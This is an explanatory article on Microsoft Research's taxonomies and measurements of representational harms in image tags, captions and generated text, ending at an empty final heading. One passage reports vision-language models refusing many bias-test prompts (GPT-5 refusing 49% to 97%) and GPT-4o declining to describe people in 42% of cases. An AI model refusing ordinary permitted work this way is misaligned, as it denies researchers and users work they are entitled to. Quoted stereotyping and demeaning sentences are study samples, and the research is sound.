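# Microsoft Research's work on defining and measuring representational harms

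## What representational harms are and which types occur in image tagging

A representational harm is damage to a social group's standing caused by how a system portrays the group or by the system's failure to recognise the group at all. The term covers harms from search engines, photo-labelling software, chatbots and other systems that describe people rather than make decisions about them. Since 2017, researchers at Microsoft Research, many of them in its FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) group, have tried to define and measure these harms, first in image labels and captions and later in generated text.

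A case from 2015 shows why a separate term seemed necessary. That May, Google released its Photos app, which sorted users' pictures by what was in them. On 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a software developer in New York, found that the app had filed pictures of him and a friend at a concert, both of whom are Black, under "gorilla", as he recalled in WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla*. Google said that it was "appalled", according to BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, and it soon stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. In The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), two former employees said that the training images had included too few Black people and that too few staff had tried the feature before its release. When the newspaper's reporters searched a test collection of 44 images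 eight years after the incident, the app still could not find a gorilla, chimpanzee, baboon, orangutan or monkey.

Much of the early research on fairness in machine learning dealt with losses such as a denied job or loan, so it had no good account of what was wrong with that label, which caused no such loss. In their 2017 conference paper *The Problem With Bias*, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach named the two kinds of harm. An allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly deprives members of a group of opportunities or resources. A representational harm occurs when a system's output affects what people believe about a group, and therefore the group's place in society. Crawford presented the distinction to a machine-learning audience that year in a keynote that Gizmodo reported on.

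Image software rarely decides who gets a job or a loan, so most of the harm it does is likely to be representational. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from this point and gives two older examples from search engines: a search for "doctor" that returned more pictures of men than of women, and a search for "Black girls" that returned pornographic sites when a search for "white girls" did not. In the paper's account, the harm is to the group's standing, so it affects every member, including those who never see the output. Alciné's own distress was real, but on this view it is separate from the representational harm.

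Katzman and colleagues argue that one label in one man's photo collection can lower the standing of a whole group because of the history behind it. People have long degraded Black people by likening them to gorillas, and the label repeats the comparison whether or not anyone at Google intended it. This argument is about what the label means, and they do not test whether seeing such tags changes how people think about anyone.

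### The complaint about "bias"

Researchers did not always use the term "representational harm" carefully. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) collected the 146 papers they could find on "bias" in software that processes written language, and sorted each by the harm it gave as its motive and the harm its technique addressed. The papers used "bias" for very different things. Those on "racial bias", for example, covered both how text depicts people and how software treats the people who write it. One reported that a language model's numerical representations placed names associated with African Americans closer to unpleasant words. Others reported that abuse-detection software rated tweets as more offensive when they had features of African-American English.

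About 16% of the papers gave only a vague motive or none, and 32% showed no apparent ethical concern, often focusing on system performance instead. Thirty papers cited allocational harms as a motive, but only four papers proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Some papers justified studying stereotypes by pointing to later harms, such as unfair filtering of job applications, without measuring them. These counts depend on the authors' reading of each paper and stop at May 2020, but a few disputed classifications would not close the gap between 30 and four.

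Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and to treat representational harms as bad in themselves, whether or not they lead to something like a lost job. They argue that language helps maintain social hierarchies, which give some groups more power, status or resources than others. People learn through language which groups exist and what to think of them, so a system that produces demeaning language is already helping to maintain the hierarchy.

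### Who did the work

The 2023 paper applied that demand to image tagging. Four of its seven authors were from Microsoft, three of them from Microsoft Research. The others were Jared Katzman from the University of Michigan, Angelina Wang from Princeton, and Morgan Scheuerman from the University of Colorado, Boulder.

The later work on text comes mostly from a neighbouring team, the Sociotechnical Alignment Center (STAC), which Wallach founded in 2022. STAC employs linguists and applied scientists as well as researchers and, according to its Microsoft Research page, focuses on measuring the risks, capabilities and performance of AI systems. The main paper on text, *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025), has twelve authors, all of whom gave Microsoft Research as their affiliation. Microsoft Research lists ten of them as STAC members,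 and an eleventh, Alexandra Chouldechova, has appeared on its *FATE* page. The two teams overlap. Wallach belongs to both, and STAC names Barocas and Su Lin Blodgett of FATE as collaborators.

### What image tagging is

An image tagger attaches words such as *beach*, *dog* or *smiling* to a picture. Katzman and colleagues contrast this with object recognition, which aims to find every object in view and often supplies its results to another machine, such as a partly self-driving car that brakes for obstacles. They describe tagging as picking out what is salient, which can include actions, facial expressions and social groups as well as objects. People use tags to search their photo collections, and screen-reading software uses them to describe pictures to blind and low-vision users. Each tag therefore amounts to a statement about who or what in the picture matters and how to describe it.

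The claim about salience is open to doubt. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), all four of whom also co-wrote the tagging paper, said that tagging aims to identify everything in an image, while captioning is concerned with salience. They wrote that a tagger could in principle return only the most salient tags, but that developers usually return the tags in which the system has most confidence. Google, for instance, claimed that its image service reported relevance and confidence separately, but the service gave the same number for both. If that is the usual practice, a list of tags reflects the system's confidence rather than anyone's judgement of importance. The point about readers still holds, because a person looking at the list can't tell which of the two it reflects.

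### The four types

Katzman and colleagues name four ways a tagger can help reproduce a harmful social hierarchy: reifying, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing.

Reifying a social group means treating it as natural and fixed, with boundaries that anyone can read from appearance. The standard example is software that sorts faces into male and female. It assumes that gender is visible and that there are only two genders, and the authors reject both assumptions. Even a system that seemed to get every gender tag right would still reify gender, because in their view no system can determine gender from a photograph. Of the four types, this one has the weakest connection to hierarchy. The paper describes how such tags reinforce beliefs about which groups exist and where their boundaries lie, but it does little to explain how that puts one group below another. Presumably, reifying groups supports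 hierarchy by making them look settled enough to rank.

Stereotyping means applying over-generalised beliefs about a group. Image taggers have labelled female doctors *nurse* because they linked features common among women, such as long hair, with an occupation. They have also labelled women on snowboards as men because they linked an activity with a gender. Both errors depict women in a narrower set of roles than they occupy.

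A tagger can also stereotype people when all its tags are correct. Some systems tend to tag images of men with their professions and images of women with their looks. A man may be correctly tagged as a lawyer and a woman as having brown hair, but across thousands of images the pattern suggests that men matter for their work and women for their appearance. Checking the accuracy of each tag won't reveal this harm, because it comes from which correct tags the system selects.

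Demeaning a group means suggesting that its members deserve less respect than other people. Racial slurs do this wherever they appear. The tag *gorilla* is harmless on a picture of a gorilla but demeaning on a picture of a Black person, so a list of banned words could catch it only by banning an ordinary noun. A tagger can also demean a group by mislabeling its traditions, as when it tags a religious group's wedding clothes as *costume*, as if they were fancy dress. A system that applies *beautiful* less often to one group than to others also demeans that group by implying that it deserves less esteem, even though no single tag is insulting.

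Erasing occurs when a system fails to recognise a social group or things tied to its identity. A tagger that does not apply *person* to people wearing hijabs erases Muslims. One whose developers gave it words for Christian objects but not *menorah* erases Judaism through its vocabulary, before it processes any images. A subtler case is a photograph of women marching for the vote that receives the tags *people*, *walking* and *street*. All three tags are accurate, but they omit that the marchers were women, which was the reason for the march. Erasing helps sustain social hierarchies by implying that a group is not worth noticing, or that the injustice done to it had nothing to do with its members' identity.

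The types can overlap. A missing *person* tag counts as erasing in the hijab example, while Wang and colleagues treat a caption's failure to mention a person as demeaning because they consider it dehumanising. Either reading is defensible, but a researcher counting cases has to pick one. Katzman and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive, because images and tags can combine in too many ways for anyone to foresee every harm. Corvi and colleagues later redefined three of the four types for text, leaving out reifying.

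### Being labelled without a say

Image taggers often sort people into groups by their looks, without their input or even their knowledge. Katzman and colleagues consider it a serious wrong to deny people the chance to identify themselves, since group membership shapes how others treat them and having no say in it is a loss of autonomy. But they don't count it as a representational harm, because it happens to a particular person and their definition covers only harms to a group's standing.

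Tagging strangers by gender can lead to all four types of representational harm. It reifies the idea that gender is visible. The system may rely on stereotypes as cues, and it may demean people by misgendering them, or by accurately applying the tag *women* to white women but not to Black women. If the available tags include no term for non-binary people, the system erases them. Gender tags also risk allocational harm, because a label that makes someone's group membership more visible can expose that person to surveillance or the loss of a job.

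The 2022 captioning paper used a version of the taxonomy presented at a 2021 workshop and counted denial of self-identification as a fifth type of representational harm. The 2023 paper does not count it, leaving four types, which fits better with a definition based on group standing. The change matters mainly to readers comparing the two papers.

### From a definition to a measurement

To measure representational harms, the group borrows terms from the social sciences, where scholars have spent decades measuring disputed ideas such as democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) set out the process in *Position*. It starts with an abstract concept such as stereotyping, which nobody can observe directly and which people define differently. They disagree, for instance, about whether a flattering generalisation counts. A researcher first narrows the idea to a systematized concept, an explicit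 definition tied to things that one can observe. For a tagger, that might be a difference between men and women in the share of their tags that concern professions rather than appearance. Operationalization then turns the definition into measurement instruments, such as a set of photographs, two word lists, instructions for the people who label the photographs and a formula for the final score. Validity is the extent to which those instruments measure what they should. A low score might mean that the tagger seldom stereotypes, or only that the instrument is faulty because its list of professions omits several that the tagger applies mostly to men. If a critic objects that the score doesn't count cases where the system labels women on snowboards as men, the problem is with the definition, and a longer word list won't fix it. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement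 Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) observes that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the vague idea to the instrument. Readers of their results then have to work out from the word lists what the researchers took stereotyping to be.

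## Measuring the harms in image tags and captions

Researchers studying image tagging also tended to go straight to measurement. Katzman and colleagues reviewed quantitative methods that researchers had presented as tests of unfairness, bias or discrimination. These researchers treated some property of a tagger as obviously bad and rarely connected it to a particular harm. Katzman and colleagues sorted the methods into five families by the belief behind each.

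### Five families of measurement

In incidence-based methods, a researcher lists tags, kinds of image, or pairings of the two that seem wrong in themselves, then searches for them in a tagger's output or training data. For stereotyping, the list might include *boyish* and *girly*. But someone has to think of every problem in advance, which is probably impossible. Any list would now include the pairing of *gorilla* with a picture of a Black person, but a researcher could easily have missed it before June 2015.

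Distribution-based methods compare the mix of tags that different groups receive. They assume that different mixes portray the groups differently, as when taggers favour professions for men and looks for women. Other versions compare each group's share of the training images with a reference, usually equal shares, or check whether a tagger exaggerates differences already in its training data. The results depend on the standard of comparison. A tagger passes the exaggeration test if it only reproduces the skew in its training data, but fails a test of equal shares if it correctly tags more ties on men than on women.

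Performance-based methods compare a system's accuracy across groups, on the premise that it should work equally well for everyone. To test for stereotyping, a researcher could check whether a tagger applies *doctor* more accurately to men than to other people. Such a test requires a correct answer for each image, but some tags, such as those for gender, can't be verified from a photograph.

Perturbation-based methods change something in a picture and check whether the tags change. Researchers have put wigs on people, generated faces with different features, and paired similar photographs of male and female chief executives. The premise is that some features, such as a person's face, should not affect some tags, such as an occupation. These methods can also test a suspected cause. If a gap between two groups shrinks when researchers remove pictures with partly hidden faces, the hidden faces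 probably explain much of the gap. But it is hard to change only one thing, since two photographs of chief executives will also differ in clothes, lighting and background.

Internals-based methods examine the system itself. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a tag. If a tagger wrongly applies *man* to a picture of a woman and the map highlights a truck, the error appears to reflect a stereotype about who drives trucks. Researchers can also check whether a tagger's internal representation of an image encodes gender even though its developers never intended it to produce gender tags. Katzman and colleagues take this as a sign that the tagger is using gender improperly, but a system can encode information that doesn't affect its output. These methods also require access to the model, which outsiders often lack.

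Stereotyping can therefore show up in all five kinds of test, and Katzman and colleagues also give an example of each kind for the other three harms. They conclude that researchers should use several measures, because each captures a different aspect of a harm and none is definitive. They also conclude that a reader can't tell from the measure alone which harm a researcher meant to study. In their examples, a tagger demeans people who aren't white if it applies *human* to them less accurately, and it erases disabled people if it stops applying *person* when someone edits an assistive device into the picture. Both are failures to recognise someone as a person, so reporting only the missing tags doesn't show which harm occurred, and Katzman and colleagues ask researchers to name it.

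Their examples show that each family can be applied to each harm, but they did not run all five on the same tagger, so they can't say how often the results would agree.

### Following a harm through a captioning system

Wang and colleagues applied the advice to captions, using several measures for each type of harm. They studied VinVL, which at the time led the public rankings for captioning a standard set of photographs. In VinVL, a vision model produces labels and other features for an image, and a language model turns them into a sentence. The researchers stressed that they wanted to develop measurements, not to audit VinVL.

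They used 17,360 images from COCO, a collection of Flickr photographs, each with five captions written by paid online workers. Another 14,560 came from Conceptual Captions, a collection of images from the web. Its captions are cleaned-up alt text, the descriptions attached to images on web pages, and their quality varies widely.

Wang and colleagues compared four stages: labels written by people, labels from VinVL's vision model, captions written by people, and captions from VinVL. (Conceptual Captions had no human labels.) The comparisons help locate the source of a harm. Suppose VinVL's caption mentions a gun that is not in the picture. If the vision model's labels don't include a gun, the mistake must have come from the language model or from the human captions used to train it. If the human captions for that picture don't mention a gun either, Wang and colleagues attribute the error to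 the system as a whole. That attribution is uncertain, because VinVL could have learned the association from human captions of other pictures.

To compare labels with sentences, the researchers reduced each caption to its objects, their attributes and the relationships between them. They then matched each word to its most common sense in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.

### Words that don't belong in the caption

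In one test for stereotyping, Wang and colleagues counted three kinds of words that VinVL should not have used: words for things that nobody can see in a picture, such as someone's mood; words more specific than the evidence allowed; and words for things that were not there. Each requires the system to add information that is not in the picture, and that information may come from a stereotype.

Most such errors have nothing to do with stereotypes, so the researchers used a formula to pick out the likelier ones. For each word sense, they calculated

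largest value over all groups of [P(group, sense) − P(group) × P(sense)]

The first term is how often the group and the word sense occur together. The product is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. In an invented set of 10,000 images, 4,000 show women, 500 have captions that mention a dress, and 350 do both. If women and dresses were unrelated, the share of images with both would be 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The actual share is 0.035, so the score is 0.015. This is above the researchers' threshold of 0.005, so they would keep *dress* for a person to look at. They ranked the words they kept by how often VinVL used them wrongly, so that repeated errors came before one-offs.

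The formula gives higher scores to common words. If only 40 of those 10,000 captions mentioned a handbag, and all 40 pictures showed women, the score would be 0.004 − 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0024. The filter would drop *handbag* even though the association was perfect. By the same arithmetic, no word can pass the threshold for a group that appears in fewer than 0.5% of the images. The filter is therefore weakest for small minorities, though researchers can lower the threshold.

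VinVL wrongly included at least one word in 65% of its COCO captions and 79% of its captions for Conceptual Captions. Wang and colleagues call these figures over-inclusive upper bounds. The figures include errors of all three kinds, whether or not a stereotype explains them, and many of these aren't really errors. For instance, WordNet treats *street* as a kind of *road*, so *street* in a caption could count as too specific if the human label was *road*. In COCO, 68% of the cases involved things supposedly absent from the picture, but the human labellers may have missed some of them.

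### Ties, dresses and chance

Wang and colleagues also tested whether VinVL's captions mentioned objects that were in the picture more often for one group than for another. They did this for each of the 500 most common types of object, using logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a mention, to control for the objects' size and position. For each type, they ran the regression on up to 1,000 random selections of 70% of the relevant images and used the results to build a 95% interval for the difference between groups.

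The interval excluded zero for 23 types of object when the researchers compared men with women, and for 20 when they compared darker-skinned with lighter-skinned people. VinVL's output was less likely to include a tie when the largest person in the picture was a woman, and less likely to include a dress when that person was a man. In some of the pictures with men, the dress was on somebody in the background, and the researchers accept that leaving it out may have been correct.

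Chance alone could produce totals like these. If there were no real differences, about 25 of 500 ordinary 95% intervals would exclude zero. The number of tests was probably lower than 500, because the researchers tested an object type only if more than 900 of its 1,000 selections contained both captions that mentioned it and captions that didn't. The main paper doesn't report how many types remained or any correction for running so many tests. If only 100 remained, chance would produce about five such results, and 23 would be strong evidence of real differences.

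The intervals are also narrower than ordinary 95% intervals because all the selections come from the same photographs and overlap heavily, so their results vary less than results from fresh samples would. For a simple average, such an interval is about two-thirds as wide as an ordinary one and excludes zero by chance about one time in five. That is only a rough guide for these regressions, which are more complicated. Still, the totals of 23 and 20 can't show that VinVL treated the groups differently. The results for ties and dresses are more plausible because they match a familiar stereotype, but they need a separate test on new images.

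### Demeaning words and missing people

Wang and colleagues also searched the captions for demeaning language. They checked words against lists of insulting terms, looked for *female* used as a noun for a woman, and looked for four context-specific harms: calling Black men *boys*, calling women *girls*, calling Black people animals, and wrongly mentioning a weapon in a picture of a Black person.

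| Captions containing | VinVL, COCO | VinVL, Conceptual Captions | People, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word on the demeaning lists (lower to upper bound) | 0 (0 to 977) | 28 (7 to 613) | 58 (13 to 2,492) |
| One of the four context-specific harms | 27 | 45 | 178 |
| *Female* as a noun for a woman | 0 | 2 | 33 |

The first row gives bounds because some words are ambiguous. The lower bound counts a word only if all its WordNet senses are on a list, the main estimate uses its most common sense, and the upper bound counts it if any sense is on a list. For COCO, the share of VinVL's captions affected therefore lies between zero and almost 6%, depending on what the words meant in context. Even the main estimate includes doubtful cases, such as a caption describing a "crazy clown" holding a blank sign.

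People appear to have written far more demeaning captions than VinVL did, but the researchers pooled five human captions for each COCO image and had only one from VinVL. If each of the 178 human cases came from a single caption, the human rate would be about 36 per 17,360 captions, much closer to VinVL's 27. Wang and colleagues suggest that VinVL scored lower because its captions were less varied. A system that writes "a person playing tennis" under many different pictures will rarely produce a demeaning caption, but it may erase people by leaving out what matters about them.

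Wang and colleagues also measured how often captions left people out, which they count as demeaning. In COCO pictures where people took up more than a tenth of the image, VinVL's captions left out darker-skinned people more often than lighter-skinned people, by 1.13 ± 1.57 percentage points. That range runs from 0.4 points in the other direction to 2.7 points, so there may be a modest gap or none. The gap was smaller in the vision model's labels (0.22 points) and in the human captions (0.03 points), and the researchers suggest that the system may be amplifying the harm. But none of the three gaps was statistically significant and their ranges overlap, so this is only a hypothesis.

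### Errors in the measuring tools

Several of these numbers depend on WordNet, which often gives the wrong meaning for a word. Its most common sense of *controller* is an accountant, though in captions the word usually means the video game device. It took *pop* to mean father, so one caption wrongly seemed to mention a person. WordNet also lacks identity words such as *non-binary* and *genderqueer*, so a search that relies on it can't find them.

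Wang and colleagues needed labels for the people in each picture to compare groups. They used those from *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, for which Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) had annotated COCO images with people's perceived gender and skin colour. The labels for the largest person in each picture allowed only male or female, and darker or lighter. These labels have the same faults as a tagger's gender tags, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using them may have erased or mislabelled some people, a harm of the kind they wanted to measure.

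The researchers found no particularly surprising harms, but they note that this may be because of the images they had. Researchers can't use a dataset to test how a system would describe a situation if none of its images show that situation.

### Captions from newer models

VinVL is now a historical example. Recent research concerns vision-language models, which take both images and text as input and can write long descriptions or answer questions about a picture.

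In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) used 700 photographs from web searches, divided equally by gender, race (five groups) and occupation (seven). They collected 16 descriptions of each photograph from six systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Doctor* was among the most distinctive words for men in two systems' descriptions, and *nurse* or *nurses* was among the most distinctive for women in two, although the photographs showed equal numbers of male and female doctors. The systems also mentioned race far less often for white people than for Black or Asian people, which treats white as the default.

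The photographs may explain part of this. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) point out that objects and backgrounds often differ between pictures of different groups, so descriptions can differ even if the model ignores gender and race. Web photographs of male and female doctors could differ in this way. Asking a model directly about a person's job or character avoids some of the problem, but models often refuse to answer. When Hirota and colleagues tried 300 prompts from each of four existing tests, GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of them, depending on the test.

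Comparing accuracy gives a more favourable picture. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) compared how often each of six openly available models got the gender of men and women wrong when captioning 2,130 COCO photographs, using the same perceived-gender labels as the VinVL study. The largest gap was 1.69 percentage points, with more errors for women. But the study counted captions with no gendered words as correct, so a model that always wrote *person* would have had a perfect score.

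The same models did much worse when Xiang and colleagues tested whether they would choose *his* or *her* to complete a sentence about a worker in a picture. Microsoft's Phi-3.5 had almost no gender gap in captioning, but on this test its error rate was 13 points higher for men than for women. MiniCPM's was more than 27 points higher for women. Xiang and colleagues warn against judging a model by a single dataset or task.

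Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same pictures. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated more than 800 images of workers whose gender was not visible. When asked to describe the images, three of the four models almost never mentioned gender. When asked to guess male or female, all four chose male for at least 88% of the hairdressers, an occupation that is 92% female in the United States. For some occupations, such as babysitting, the models' internal representations leaned female even though their answers were mostly male. The forced guesses are weak evidence of harm in ordinary captions, which usually left gender out, but they show that a model can write neutral captions and still have a strong male default.

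Most of these studies focus on gender, but *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* by Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) tests descriptions of disabled people. They asked 15 models to describe the person in each of 200 synthetic images, then repeated the request with a statement that the person might have a particular type of disability. Although the images were the same, many of the new descriptions added guesses about the person's feelings or struggles. The share of new descriptions with unsupported inferences, as judged by a language model, ranged from 3% for GPT-4o to 94% for Google's small Gemma 3 model. GPT-4o's rate is low partly because it declined, fully or in part, to describe the person in 42% of cases. The prompt invited speculation by asking the models to take a possible disability into account, so the results may not apply to captions written without that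 hint.

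## Defining and annotating the harms in generated text

A chatbot's reply often has no reference to check it against, as a caption has its picture, so someone has to judge it from its wording and context. For *FairPrism* (2023), Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues gathered such judgements on 5,000 examples, each an English prompt and an AI system's response. Fleisig was at the University of California, Berkeley, and the other eight authors listed Microsoft Research as their affiliation.

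### The FairPrism dataset

The prompts came from two existing collections, and all concerned groups defined by gender or sexuality. Three-quarters of the responses came from OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and the rest came from XLNet. All three models are now obsolete. In half the examples the system replies to the user, as a chatbot would, and in the other half it continues the user's text, as email autocomplete does. A continuation usually has to keep to the user's viewpoint, which leaves less room to object to a prejudiced prompt.

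The researchers sorted the responses by toxicity with an automatic classifier and took roughly equal numbers from each of five levels. The dataset therefore covers subtle cases as well as blatant ones, but its proportion of harmful responses doesn't measure how often these systems produce them.

The researchers recruited 206 crowdworkers to resemble the US population, and three of them labelled each example. They rated the prompt and the response separately for stereotyping and for demeaning, choosing "not at all", "somewhat" or "very" each time. They also named the group concerned and noted whether the response agreed with, disagreed with or ignored any harm in the prompt. This last label identifies responses that seem harmless on their own. In one example, the user writes "You're too pretty to be gay" and the system thanks them without challenging the stereotype.

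FairPrism defines stereotyping text as text that describes a group in line with a widely held, over-generalised view, whether flattering or not. Demeaning text insults a group, disrespects it or damages its reputation. Both definitions also cover text about an individual whom readers may assume to be a member of the group, for instance because of a name or pronoun. Merely mentioning a stereotype doesn't count, as when a user complains about people who say that women belong in the kitchen.

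Researchers have to request access to the data. On the request page, *FairPrism* (2023), Microsoft discourages training a harm-detecting classifier on the examples, because developers who do so can no longer use them to measure harm. It also discourages repeatedly tuning a system to a single score, because the system will end up fitting the dataset. It adds that the examples are less suitable for harms unrelated to gender and sexuality, for countries other than the United States and Canada, and for languages other than English.

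### Where the annotators disagreed

Fleisig and colleagues expected people to disagree about such texts, so they published each worker's ratings instead of a majority label. Corvi and colleagues, four of whom had worked on FairPrism, later examined some of the results. Annotators often disagreed about "Keep your daughters locked up!" They consistently judged that a pun using *fruit* as a slur for gay people was stereotyping or demeaning, but differed considerably over the degree.

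Corvi and colleagues blame the disagreement on the instructions, which told workers to rate a harmful text as "very" stereotyping or demeaning if it targeted a group and "somewhat" if it targeted an individual, but left unclear what else should affect the rating. One worker might rate the pun higher because it contains a slur, while another might rate it lower because it is a joke. The reanalysis covers only six examples, so it can't show how much of the disagreement in the dataset comes from the unclear instructions.

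### Words, purpose and effects

Researchers sometimes use "harm" for what a system does and sometimes for what happens as a result. To separate the two, Corvi and colleagues use speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin developed to explain how people do things by speaking.

Their example is "Can you pass the salt?" The words and their order are the locution. The purpose, a request, is the illocutionary act. Its immediate linguistic result, or illocutionary effect, is that the speaker has asked the hearer for something. Perlocutionary effects are what happens next in the world, such as the hearer passing the salt, throwing it, or passing the pepper instead.

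In this framework, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are illocutionary acts. The representational harm is a perlocutionary effect of those acts, the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy.

Corvi and colleagues locate the meaning of an utterance in the hearer's uptake, the process of interpreting it and working out its purpose. They don't explain that purpose by what the speaker intended, as many theorists do, because they reject the idea that a language system intends anything. A system's output follows the conventions of human speech, so a reader can recognise "Keep your daughters locked up!" as an order even though nobody meant to give one. This approach avoids any claim about a machine's mind, but it makes the result depend on the reader. Shared conventions let readers agree on the purpose of most sentences, though perhaps not the ones that divided FairPrism's annotators.

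### Three definitions and 36 patterns

The new definitions use two kinds of comparison from linguistic anthropology. One is about whether people are similar or different, and the other is about authenticity, or what makes someone a "real" member of a group.

A stereotyping act presents the members of a group as similar to one another and different from other people, and treats some characteristic as a mark of authentic membership. The sentence "Gay men are not very masculine" does this by treating a lack of masculinity as part of being a gay man. The characteristic can be flattering or neutral.

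A demeaning act disempowers a group by presenting it as different from others, without suggesting that any characteristic determines who belongs to it. Corvi and colleagues give the example "Obviously bisexuals are messed up", which stigmatises bisexual people but, in their reading, doesn't suggest that being messed up makes someone bisexual.

An erasing act disempowers a group by making a whole hierarchy look simpler or more uniform than it is. For example, "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing" denies that one group in the range of sexualities exists.

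Corvi and colleagues then divide the three acts into patterns, grouped by illocutionary effect. Their list has four patterns for stereotyping, 20 for demeaning and 12 for erasing. In the examples below, X stands for a group.

| Act | Effect | Patterns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Stereotypes the group | 4 | "X should be [characteristic]" |
| Demeaning | Stigmatises it | 7 | "Being X is a sin" |
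| Demeaning | Sets it or a member apart | 5 | "They're not a real X" |
| Demeaning | Reduces it to a few features | 4 | "X are so brave in the face of so much adversity" |
| Demeaning | Dehumanises it | 4 | "X are such babies" |
| Erasing | Treats unequal needs, experiences or responsibility as equal | 6 | "No exceptions for X!" |
| Erasing | Makes different people indistinguishable | 6 | "There's no such thing as X" |

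To make the list more complete, the researchers checked each act against the philosopher John Searle's classes of illocutionary act, which include statements, orders and promises. A system can dehumanise a group by saying that its members are babies, by urging others to discipline them like children, or by threatening to treat them like animals. A definition limited to descriptions could miss the last two.

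The boundaries between the acts are less clear than the definitions suggest. "They're not a real X" is clearly about authenticity, yet it appears under demeaning. Corvi and colleagues could answer that the sentence doesn't name a characteristic as the test of membership, but an annotator would need that explained. Excessive praise also appears twice, as a form of stereotyping in their discussion and as a pattern of demeaning in their list.

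Applying some erasing patterns requires a political judgement. One pattern, for example, covers statements that a group shouldn't get special treatment. Such a statement is erasing only if it disempowers the group, and people who disagree about disability accommodations or affirmative action will also disagree about whether it does.

### Sally, women and daughters

Both papers classify "Women are terrible at math" as stereotyping. Fleisig and colleagues also count "Sally is terrible at math" as stereotyping, though to a lesser extent. Corvi and colleagues reply that nothing in the sentence connects Sally's ability with gender. Sally may simply be bad at maths, and may not be a woman or even human. They call this a harm of individual characterisation, which concerns someone's position in a local hierarchy, such as a family or workplace, rather than the standing of a social group.

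This is reasonable for a single sentence. As with image tags, though, a stereotype may appear only across many outputs, such as a thousand school stories in which girls struggle with maths far more often than boys. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework identifies particular behaviours and would need some adapting to cover differences in distribution or performance.

Corvi and colleagues have a stronger case with the sentence "Keep your daughters locked up!" FairPrism defines stereotyping as a kind of description, and its definitions don't clearly cover orders, which may explain why annotators disagreed. In the new taxonomy, the sentence is demeaning because it urges people to treat someone like a child, an animal or an object. Corvi and colleagues take "daughters" to stand for young women in general, which is also an inference about group membership, though a safer one than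 the inference from Sally's name.

The new definitions also cover a text in which the speaker compares women to Ferraris, which one can admire but never get. Fleisig and colleagues considered it neither stereotyping nor demeaning. Corvi and colleagues call it demeaning because it turns women into objects, and that label is easy to accept. They also call it stereotyping because it implies that real women are unobtainable. Another reader might think the speaker was only complaining about bad luck, so the definitions still leave room for disagreement.

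### From the taxonomy to annotation guidelines

Corvi and colleagues set out, in order, the further decisions needed to label text with this taxonomy. For example, a company checking a writing assistant for gender-related harms would first decide whether crowdworkers, people with relevant experience, or a language model will label the text. It would then decide whether to label only the three broad acts or the individual patterns.

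Next the company decides whether its scope will include only broadly experienced hierarchies, such as those of gender and race, or also local ones and narrower ones, such as rivalries between sports teams. After choosing gender, it decides which groups to cover, such as non-binary and trans people as well as men and women, and which acts and patterns to look for.

The company must then define its terms precisely enough for annotators to apply them. If the guidelines treat comparing people to animals as dehumanising, they should specify whether calling a woman a lioness counts. Examples, counterexamples and edge cases help. Finally, the company tests the guidelines and revises them.

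Corvi and colleagues predict that annotators will agree more often if they make these narrower judgements instead of rating how harmful a text is. They don't test the prediction, and it could be wrong, since 36 patterns with uncertain boundaries give people more ways to disagree. A simple test would have two groups label the same FairPrism examples, one with the old instructions and one with the new.

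Even a large improvement wouldn't show that the labels were valid, because annotators might agree that a sentence fits a pattern while disagreeing about whether it harms anyone. Fleisig and colleagues kept the individual ratings partly because some disagreement reflects real differences between people, which stricter instructions could hide.

### Disputes about what the harm is

Corvi and colleagues also reclassify two items from the image-tagging paper. Katzman and colleagues treated reifying as a type of representational harm, but in the new framework it is an illocutionary effect of stereotyping, demeaning and erasing. Katzman and colleagues also thought that denying people the chance to identify themselves could lead to the other harms. Corvi and colleagues instead treat this denial as an effect of any act that describes people as members of a group.

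In their earlier paper, Katzman and colleagues say that a tagger reifies gender when it labels a stranger *woman*, even if the tag implies nothing about what women are like. The tag isn't obviously stereotyping or demeaning, and it is erasing only if the system makes gender look simpler than it is. Someone who looks only for stereotyping, demeaning and erasing could therefore miss something that Katzman and colleagues count as a harm.

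Chien and Danks (2024), both at the University of California, San Diego, raise a more basic objection in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*. They criticise most existing definitions for describing observable behaviour and leaving out mental effects. They want the definition to include changes in thought, feeling and emotion that may injure someone. A stereotype might lead a person to consider fewer careers, or make someone anxious about confirming it. Psychologists already have questionnaires to measure states such as distress, social anxiety and regret over decisions. Chien and Danks admit that asking users to fill one in after every conversation would be impractical and would bias the results, so researchers would often have to infer mental changes from behaviour.

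Corvi and colleagues reply that the two taxonomies complement each other because one classifies effects on people and the other classifies what systems do. This is true of the lists, but the papers also differ on which effects count as harms. Chien and Danks describe a borrower who gets a loan but learns that an algorithm rated them a credit risk. If the borrower wrongly comes to think less of themselves, that may be a representational harm. Corvi and colleagues would count it as one only if the output also entrenched a social hierarchy. They would also count a demeaning sentence as harmful even if it didn't change anyone's thoughts or feelings.

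### Can a text show entrenchment?

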